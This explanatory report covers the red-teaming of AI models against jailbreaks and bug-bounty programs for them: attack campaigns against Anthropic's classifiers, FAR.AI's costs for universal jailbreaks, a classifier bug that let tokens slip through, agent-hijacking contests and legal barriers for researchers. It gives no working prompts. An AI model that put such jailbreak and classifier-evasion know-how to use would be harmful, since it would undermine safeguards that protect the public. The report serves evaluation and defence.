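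Participants in a bounty program competed for rewards of up to $35,000 by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get a model to answer all eight of a set of forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each answer had to earn at least half the detail score of an unprotected model's answer. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. They did get some forbidden answers, though, and one attack that took 30 hours to develop met the standard on at least six of the eight questions.

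Statisticians have a quick way to turn a run of failures into an upper limit, called the rule of three. Suppose each attempt has the same small chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the rest. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The limit is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For Anthropic's test, that is 3/198,000, or about 1 in 66,000 per attempt. If the true chance were higher, testers would have found a universal jailbreak in more than 95% of campaigns this size.

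Even if its assumptions hold, this limit gives little assurance that a second campaign of the same size would fail. If the true chance were 1 in 66,000, that campaign would have a 95% chance of success.

The earlier versions of Anthropic's system are a useful comparison.

| Classifier system | Attempts | Attacks that answered at least six of eight questions | Such attacks per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
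|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Version tested for production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on a single attack. At the previous generation's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce none about a third of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns. The new system may well be the strongest of the four, but this test alone can't show that.

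A deeper problem with the rule of three is that attackers learn, so their attempts are not independent. Someone developing a jailbreak may fail thousands of times, using each refusal to work out what to change, and then succeed with almost every later attempt. If the 198,000 attempts amounted to 100 separate lines of attack, the rule would give a limit of 3% per line, far higher than 1 in 66,000. Nobody can say how many lines there were, because it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. Even the count of attempts depends on a judgment, since Anthropic counted only participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused, in order to leave out people who were using the program for something else.

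Attempts in a bounty are also not a random sample of the attacks a system will face. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage version found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 190,000 on the success rate. Yet Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The limit does not apply to these red-teamers because the sample included nobody like them.

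A null result is stronger evidence when the same test has found weaknesses elsewhere. Participants in Anthropic's bounty found universal jailbreaks in two earlier versions of the system, so they could evidently recognize and exploit a weakness. The null result still applies only to the system as they tested it. Anthropic found during development that ordinary software bugs around the classifiers could act as jailbreaks, and a later update can introduce such a bug.

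### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard offers a broader comparison because it tested the main models of four companies with the same attacks in June and July 2026. Its 360 harmful goals were split evenly among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that would be hard to pass off as innocent, and half were openly harmful. The attacks combined 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. The techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways, so FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer assemble another 500.

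Testing every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in stages. It first tried each combination on eight goals per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. It tried the combinations that passed on 24 more goals, with the same pass mark. It then tested those that passed again on all 72 goals in the domain and applied the 75% threshold.

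Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The red-teamer's hit rate was about 12 times that of random search on Grok and about 26 times on Gemini. This is direct evidence that a skilled attacker's odds of success can't be estimated well from those of a random attempt, at least when a system has weaknesses to find.

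FAR.AI spent about $58 on random search for each universal jailbreak it found in Grok 4.5, and about $278 for each one in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one, allowing for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that it works reliably. Random search found none in biology. In the other domains, the estimates range from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the cheap first screening would pay more, up to $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini. Gemini's cost is therefore "under $300" by only one method, but the models rank in the same order by every method.

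FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak of that model in biology.

The figure of about $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was calculated differently, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak to price. It used the rule of three: if a pool of combinations contains no successes, one can be 95% confident that a typical pool of that size would contain fewer than three. An attacker drawing at random would then have to try at least a third of a pool, on average, to find one, which FAR.AI estimated would cost $14,200. The estimate is reasonable for someone searching at random with FAR.AI's toolkit, but an attacker using another method or toolkit might spend less.

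UK AISI, for example, found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, often within a few hours. Some worked on long agent tasks and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. UK AISI could see the classifiers' outputs in real time, whereas FAR.AI sent fixed attacks through an ordinary chat interface and did not revise them after refusals. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. The two groups' results also differed on GPT-5.5, which UK AISI had broken and FAR.AI could not.

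Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that its test is deliberately not the hardest one possible. Failing it shows that a provider has left common attacks open, as two of the four companies had. Passing it shows that the provider has dealt with those attacks, but not that its system would hold up against a capable team.

### Cost as a measure

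Asking how much time and money it takes to break a system is still more useful than asking whether it can be broken, since the answer to the second question has almost always been yes. These amounts can be compared across companies, over time, and with what different attackers could spend. Measuring them also fits what safeguards can realistically do, which is to make misuse slow and expensive enough that many people give up.

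It is hard to decide what to include in the cost of an attack. FAR.AI counts fees for using the models, but not the labor of building the toolkit or the risk that an attacker gets banned or reported. Those omissions make an attack look cheaper than it would be for a beginner. Other omissions make it look more expensive. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, so the next person pays nothing. A specialist with a stock of earlier attacks may need only a few hours, which could cost much less than $14,000.

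FAR.AI's labels need careful interpretation for the same reason. It calls safeguards "strong" when a universal jailbreak costs more than $5,000 to find. That is much more than $58, but it would hardly deter a well-funded group planning a mass-casualty attack. An attacker who can't afford to break one model can also turn to a cheaper target, so for any particular kind of harm, the cost of breaking the most weakly defended model able to help matters most.

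### The charge of security theater

These disputes over numbers would have been difficult a few years ago, when many red teams published almost none. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. It found little agreement on what red-teaming was for or how to do it. Goals were often as broad as finding "harmful" behavior. Crowdworkers with limited time tended to return to easily produced harms, which left harder ones untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of what had gone wrong.

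Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on" security theater, a term that usually means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They allow that companies may be using red-teaming well in private. They propose questions for organizers to answer, such as which version the team tested, what resources it had, whether others could reproduce the work, and what level of risk would be acceptable.

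Much of the 2024 criticism no longer applies to the best tests. Anthropic and FAR.AI state their goals, the access testers had, the number of attacks and the threshold for success. Testing has also changed the products. Anthropic replaced its separate filters for requests and answers after red-teamers learned to get around them, and the rate of serious flaws fell by about half. OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 10% of cyber tasks at first and on none after the company added further protections.

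The question about acceptable risk remains largely unanswered. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. That is sensible, but its public account doesn't give the minimum number of hours this should take, or specify who the attackers would be and what access they would have. Unless a provider commits to a threshold beforehand, it can treat almost any result as good enough. Red-teaming has a strong record of finding flaws to fix, but a much weaker one as grounds for declaring a system safe.

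### Common standards

Shared standards could make it harder for providers to choose the measure that suits them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in 2026 by the research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations, which include reporting results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and false-positive rates on harmless prompts. Developers would also report in a standard way how easily testers can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs once they do. These reports would supply the two most important facts that a success rate alone omits: how often a system blocks harmless requests and how good the help obtained through a jailbreak is.

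Other recommendations address results that go out of date or apply to only one product. Companies often offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, so GovAI recommends a separate report for each major version of the service. It also wants developers to specify how they will tighten safeguards as models become more useful for biological work, and to explain how they reassess those safeguards after new findings. Under the last two recommendations, researchers with legitimate needs would get access after vetting, with extra oversight if the model's own restrictions are relaxed.

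GovAI acknowledges that current tests focus on the model and provide little information about access controls or monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results from the whole system and indicate which kinds of attacker the system can withstand. These would be more informative than a single score but much harder to test, because testers would have to imitate each kind of attacker. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a separate industry proposal for rating the severity of individual jailbreaks.

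FAR.AI's less ambitious Minimal Standard requires only that a model resist common attacks that other companies have working defenses against. A government buyer could hold models to it today without deciding how much protection is enough.

Any fixed test loses value once providers can train against it. FAR.AI reworks published attacks instead of copying them and plans to revise its list, while Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But private items are harder for outsiders to check, and neither approach replaces people looking for unlisted attacks. A standard could require both a fixed test, for comparing companies, and an open-ended one, in which skilled testers work for a stated number of hours with stated access and publish their results even if they find nothing.

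## How do safety bug bounties work, and what have they found?

A safety bug bounty keeps outsiders attacking a system after the hired red team has finished. Providers generally pay red teams for their time but bounty participants only for results, so they can invite hundreds of people at little cost if they can define in advance what counts as a result. Software companies have long done this for ordinary security bugs, but few AI companies attempt it for jailbreaks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded them.

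### The parts of a program

Anthropic runs its standing jailbreak bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the bounty covers universal jailbreaks that get past the company's classifiers and draw out detailed information about biological threats. People who find a flaw in Anthropic's websites or servers must report it elsewhere. Participants have to apply, and Anthropic gives those it accepts free access to its latest model with the live classifiers attached, for authorized testing only.

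To prove a jailbreak, participants must get the model to answer a set of harmful biology questions that Anthropic shares only with them. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed.

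Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic, while running earlier campaigns, raised rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for attacks that worked on fewer questions. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants got practice questions and the rubrics used to grade them, which improved the reports they sent in. Changes like these affect what people look for and what they report. If reports of narrow jailbreaks become rarer after the reward for them falls, the safeguards may have improved, or testers may have stopped submitting them.

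### Why a jailbreak fits the software model badly

Anthropic also has a bounty for ordinary security bugs, with rules typical of the software industry. Reporters have to supply a working demonstration and steps to reproduce the flaw. If several people report the same flaw, only the first gets paid, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single reward. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from this program and asks people to report them by email instead. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a study of Google's programs, describes how reviewers at Google split a report into separate product bugs and send each one to the team responsible. These practices assume that a flaw behaves the same way every time, that a particular team is responsible for it and that it can be fixed.

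A jailbreak may work only occasionally. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains that when Google's staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behavior appears about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, a reviewer who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). Closely related models can also respond differently, and a problem may disappear and return as Google retunes a model.

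OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty requires attacks that use hidden text to hijack someone else's AI agent to work at least half the time. If an attack works exactly half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. But an attack that works one time in ten could do a lot of damage if a criminal planted it on thousands of web pages. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, calls the threshold far too high for this reason. It also quotes a softer version of the rule, which accepts less reliable attacks if they have a high impact and the researcher can show that they aren't a fluke. Asking every reporter for the number of successes in 100 tries would be simpler and would let OpenAI weigh reliability against harm.

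Several vendors may share the same weakness. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that got ChatGPT to produce graphic images also worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. The security company Mindgard found this using a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for such content. When a weakness is shared, neither company has an obvious duty to pay for the discovery. Independent bounties are one way to pay for these findings. 0DIN, for example, accepts jailbreaks of commonly used models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and others, and its *Program Scope* lists payment levels from $500 to $15,000.

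Finally, no single patch fixes a jailbreak. OpenAI once excluded all model safety issues from its bounty on Bugcrowd because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A provider can retrain a classifier, but it may not know in advance which other attacks the new version will stop. Duplicate reports are also hard to identify. If one round of retraining stops thirty reported jailbreaks, the provider could argue that it owes thirty rewards or one.

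### Programs that pay for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI avoid much of this by paying for a specific result instead of for jailbreaks in general. Reviewers can check each submission against a fixed list of questions, and requiring a universal technique rules out most minor tricks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks.

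Anthropic has raised its maximum reward with each program. Its invitation-only program of August 2024 offered up to $15,000. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, from May 2025, announced rewards of up to $25,000 for breaking an unreleased version of the classifiers, and the standing program now pays up to $35,000. People outside the program can report universal jailbreaks for biological threats through a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

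In July 2026 Anthropic opened another HackerOne program, for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit findings for review but offers no payment in its announcement. The contrast with the biology program is odd, because a report about Fable 5's cyber safeguards had just led to the model's suspension. Some researchers will report for credit or out of duty, but those who could do paid security work instead have little reason to spend a week on it.

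OpenAI's biology bounty began as a series of short competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find a single prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions, covered only the Codex desktop app and again offered $25,000 to the first winner. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned the competitions into an ongoing private program for its frontier models, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Unlike the earlier rules, the announcement doesn't say whether only the first winner is paid. It gives no results from the earlier rounds.

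The rule against triggering moderation is good because it makes entrants beat all the safeguards, not just the model's trained refusals. The single-prompt requirement is more questionable. It makes judging easy, but it excludes techniques that need a small adjustment for each question, which a patient attacker could use almost as well. Anthropic's sliding scale can reward such techniques, but it leads to more argument over how much they are worth.

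Both companies' paid jailbreak programs now concentrate on biology. This focus is defensible, since a successful biological attack could kill a great many people. But it leaves out fraud, sexual images of real people and most of the other abuse that providers report.

### Programs that exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced on March 25, 2026, is open to more people and covers different flaws. OpenAI pays for reports of attacks that hijack its agents, harmful actions by the agents, leaks of its proprietary information and ways to evade account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though the examples OpenAI gives are mild, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat what any search engine would find. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix.

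Google has explained its exclusion most fully. Brown and Jaycox give three reasons:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess.
- Jailbreaks are hard to tell apart, which makes it difficult to pay only the first person to report each one.
- A model may have an infinite number of them, and fully preventing them may be impossible.

The first reason makes sense for a security team, whose job is to protect users' accounts and data, but it overlooks misuse that harms people outside the conversation. The second problem, duplicates, is real, and Anthropic and OpenAI have avoided it rather than solved it. Anthropic decides for itself what is new, and a prize for the first winner is paid only once. The third reason is a good argument against an unlimited budget, but a bounty can be useful without finding every jailbreak, because it also shows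 how much work the next one takes. Together, Google's reasons make a strong case against paying for every jailbreak and a weaker one against a capped prize for universal jailbreaks.

In 2024, Brown and Jaycox said Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to rate and deduplicate them. Google's dedicated AI program of October 2025 still excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants people to report harmful content through buttons in its products, which also record the model and the context. The program's largest listed reward, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher figure, which probably includes bonuses.

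Meta accepts only those reports about its language models that demonstrate a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. SpaceXAI pays $250 to $20,000 for security bugs but directs jailbreak reports to a safety email address, according to rules it published under its former name, xAI. Mindgard's image jailbreak would therefore probably have earned nothing from SpaceXAI or from OpenAI's public program.

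| Program | Pays for jailbreaks? | What it covers | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Yes, if universal | Biological threats | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber | Accepts them, no payment announced | Cyberattacks | None announced |
| OpenAI, biology | Yes, if universal | Biological threats | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | No | Agents, proprietary information, account controls | $7,500 reported |
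| Google, AI program | No | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | $20,000, or $30,000 with probable bonuses |
| Meta | No | Privacy and security flaws | Varies, $500 minimum |
| SpaceXAI | No | Security flaws | $20,000 |
| 0DIN (independent) | Yes | Widely used models from many vendors | $15,000 |

The $7,500 figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, an aggregator's summary of a trade-press report, so it is less certain than the others.

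These exclusions create a mismatch between the problems companies pay people to report and the problems that occur. Piao and colleagues compared disclosure policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most incidents involved content safety, while the policies concentrated on technical flaws. Incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, which probably includes shocking outputs more often than quiet data leaks. Even so, a company that takes reports of harmful content only through a feedback button gives skilled testers no financial reason to look for it.

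### Anthropic's public challenge

The best-documented result comes from a week in February 2025, when Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time, and an automated grader checked each answer. The challenge opened on February 3 without prize money. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

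No entry passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged one universal. It judged another borderline because its creator had to feed the model parts of the last answer and substantially change the attack for some other questions. The remaining two didn't qualify as universal. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and added awards for the other two winners, $55,000 in total.

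Anthropic reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Exactly 339 people also passed the first level, so the participant count may leave out people who tried but didn't pass any level.

The automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all results. These errors probably didn't change who won, because most people submitted again and Anthropic regraded the two who had stopped one level short.

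Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. The grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally investigate users who kept triggering them and could update the defenses. Both points are fair, but a real attacker isn't limited to a week, and the four winners needed nearly all of it.

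*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier private bounty that nobody won. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get a prototype to answer ten questions, for up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 of them took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours at the midpoint, and the often-quoted figure of 3,000 is the low end of the estimate. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical as a product. The public challenge tested a version that was practical to use, and participants broke it within a week.

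One entry in the private bounty looked like a universal jailbreak but actually exploited a programming error, which let up to 128 tokens, or fragments of words, reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers didn't count it because they were testing the classifier. An attacker would have found it just as useful, which is a good reason for a bounty to test the finished product and pay for any exploit that works.

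### Prize contests

Several providers can share the cost of a contest, which makes contests well suited to testing for weaknesses that their models have in common. The security company Gray Swan runs its contests on a public platform called the Arena. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's largest competition yet opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents through prompt injection, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until November 2.

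In the first Arena contest, in September 2024, contestants tried to make chatbots break their own rules and succeeded against every vendor's models. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants often broke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. He said models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. These are a founder's recollections, not measured rates, though they fit what UK AISI found at the time.

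The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's online community grew to about 15,000 people. But Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to test frontier systems, because attacking an agent takes more technical setup than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan has responded with beginner challenges, certificates and a route into its professional testing work.

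The Arena's rules require a human participant to drive each AI agent under test. Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that is doing things it shouldn't. The company also watches for agents that break out of the test environment.

Sponsors know in advance what a contest will cost, and it tests many models under similar conditions. But once the contest ends, newly released models don't benefit from it unless their providers reuse the attacks, and contestants with new ideas have to submit them elsewhere.

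### OpenAI's six rewards

According to the June 2026 critique, OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty has given only six rewards since July 2025, and the average over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The program excludes jailbreaks, so this low count doesn't show how many jailbreaks people have found or reported. The critique discusses OpenAI's biology program separately.

The start date is also doubtful. OpenAI announced the program in March 2026, only about three months before the critique appeared. Within days of the announcement, Bugcrowd showed two rewards averaging $500, according to the news site DIGIT. A private trial before the announcement would explain both such early rewards and the July date.

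Six is still a small number compared with OpenAI's security bounty, which had rewarded 409 flaws since April 2023, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The critique offers three possible explanations for the low safety count. The most likely, in its view, is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. The others are that too few people know about the program, or that OpenAI is interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why.

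### What the money buys

Average payments differ widely between programs, partly because the programs pay for different things.

| Program and period | Total paid | Findings | Average per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic public challenge, February 2025 | $55,000 | 4 winning entries | $13,750 |
| Meta, all products, 2024 | Over $2.3 million | Nearly 600 valid reports | At least $3,800 |
| Google, generative AI, first year or so | Over $50,000 | About 23 reports that led to fixes | About $2,100 |
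| OpenAI security bounty, three months to March 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | $591 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, three months to June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | $250 |

The Google average is rough because SecurityWeek, which puts Google's total payouts for AI flaws at more than $430,000 by October 2025, doesn't give the number of findings. Brown and Jaycox counted more than 140 reports, of which about one in six led to a fix, but Google may have paid for some of the others.

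A bug bounty program takes staff time to review submissions, as well as money for rewards. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) reports nearly 10,000 submissions, so its staff had to read about 16 for every one they paid for. Jailbreaks would take more work to review, because a reviewer may have to try each one many times. This helps explain why the programs that pay for jailbreaks make people apply first.

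Participants care about the likely reward for their time. Suppose a program offers $50,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, and a tester expects to need 200 hours and has a 5% chance of winning. The expected reward is 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500, or $12.50 an hour. With OpenAI's earlier prize of $25,000, the same tester would expect $6.25 an hour.

Competition lowers the expected hourly rate further. Suppose that 20 equally skilled people enter, each with a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so the expected payout is about $32,000. If each person works 200 hours, that averages $8 an hour. Partial awards can raise the rate considerably. If the original tester also had a 30% chance of earning $5,000 for an incomplete result, the expected rate would rise from $12.50 to $20 an hour.

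The figures from Anthropic's public challenge were close to the invented ones. Its $55,000 in prizes works out to about $15 an hour over roughly 3,700 hours, and all of it went to four entries. The hourly rate is much higher when only the winners' hours are counted. Cunningham and colleagues report that the four universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's earlier classifiers took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own estimates. At $25,000 apiece, that would be more than $900 an hour, but it leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing.

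People also enter for fun, reputation or a job. Those who need the income can look elsewhere, including at the same company's other programs. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes rewards for exceptional security flaws that are more than three times what OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak. That gap is not typical of the industry. Piao and colleagues found that, of 33 bounties with published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary bugs, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

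Someone who already has a jailbreak can earn up to $50,000 for reporting it, without the expense of searching for one. Bounties may therefore be better at drawing out jailbreaks that people have already found than at funding new searches. For a long search with a small chance of success, a provider will probably do better to pay testers by the hour.

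## What stops outsiders from testing and reporting?

Someone who finds a jailbreak outside a bounty program has usually broken the provider's rules just by looking for it. Reporting it means admitting this to a company that can close their account and may not reply. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who find dangerous flaws have no safe and reliable way to report them. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave heads FAR.AI. Both write from experience and would benefit from the changes they propose.

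### Rules against probing

A provider often can't tell from a conversation whether someone wants to use a harmful answer or report it. Usage policies therefore forbid the request in either case, and a provider can ban a researcher under the same rule as a would-be poisoner who asks the same questions. Anthropic's bounty participants have permission to test, but most other people have to use an ordinary account.

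An account ban can end a research project. In January 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen described one such case in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Southen had shown that the image generator Midjourney could closely reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again when he opened a new account to continue.

The legal risk is harder to judge. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. A person who types prompts into their own account is therefore unlikely to face prosecution in the United States. Someone who returns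 under a false name after a ban faces more legal risk, and a company could sue either person for breach of contract.

Researchers also cannot be sure that copyright law allows their testing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have an exemption, and AI researchers asked for a similar one to test generative models for bias and other harmful output. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought that platforms' control over access, rather than the DMCA, was hindering the research. This offers some reassurance about copyright, but researchers still depend on the companies' permission. They may also be unable to afford a lawsuit, even if they would probably win.

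### Safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and colleagues proposed legal and technical safe harbors for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed their disclosure rules, and would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Independent bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers so that companies didn't choose their own critics. Companies could also explain each suspension and let the researcher appeal.

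Account protection is the harder part to grant. If anyone could claim it, people caught seeking harmful help would say they were doing research. Vetting reduces that problem but excludes many of the amateurs and newcomers who make outside testing valuable. An appeal is a reasonable compromise for researchers who can document their work, although it comes after the ban has interrupted them.

The protection that providers offer is mostly legal, and it mostly covers ordinary security research. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated February 2025, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. However, the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and doesn't mention account bans. Anthropic still invites jailbreak reports by email, but a researcher who sends one may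 not know whether the promise of no legal action covers the testing that led to it.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounties, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its clients can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, not to sue over it, and to waive conflicting terms of service. The safe harbor closes the gap in Anthropic's wording for any company that adopts it, but covers only that company's own systems. A researcher who wants to test whether a jailbreak also works on other companies' systems needs permission from each of them.

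Anthropic's policy leaves the question of whether a researcher acted in good faith to the company's "sole determination". Most companies probably don't want to sue a helpful researcher, but a promise not to sue is worth less when the company making it also decides whether it applies. An independent reviewer for disputed cases would help, especially when the researcher's findings have embarrassed the company.

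### Testing for illegal images

A company can waive its own right to sue, but it can't give anyone permission to commit a crime. This matters most for sexual images of children. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, discusses these images under the heading of strict liability, which covers offenses a person can commit without harmful intent. If a researcher tests whether an image generator will produce such an image and it does, the researcher may have committed a crime by making it, and may commit another by keeping it as evidence or sending it to the provider.

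In the UK, making, possessing or distributing these images is illegal even when they are AI-generated. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law blocks companies from testing whether their models can produce such images, or exposes them to significant legal risk if they try. As a result, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or check that a fix has worked. A provider could test its request filter with the image generator switched off, but it wouldn't learn what the generator would produce if a request got through.

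The problem is growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to remove them, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the increase over the previous year as 26,385%, which implies only 13 videos in 2024. Many of the videos may come from models that offenders have modified to make them, so better testing by mainstream providers would address only part of the problem.

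Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a legal defense for authorized testers who check whether a system was built or adapted to produce illegal images, or whether an ordinary system can be used to produce them. The defense can also cover extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made without their consent. Ministers will be able to authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorization, and the rules can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

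Section 111 took effect on June 29, 2026, but does not itself protect testers. Ministers must first write regulations setting out the defense, and Parliament must approve them. Each tester then needs an authorization. The memorandum's reasons for this two-step approach are that AI changes quickly and that the conditions will be technical.

Requiring authorization is sensible because offenders would abuse a general exemption for research. But independent researchers without authorization will have no more legal protection than before. The defense also applies only to UK offenses, so a British company that runs its tests on servers abroad may also need to comply with another country's law.

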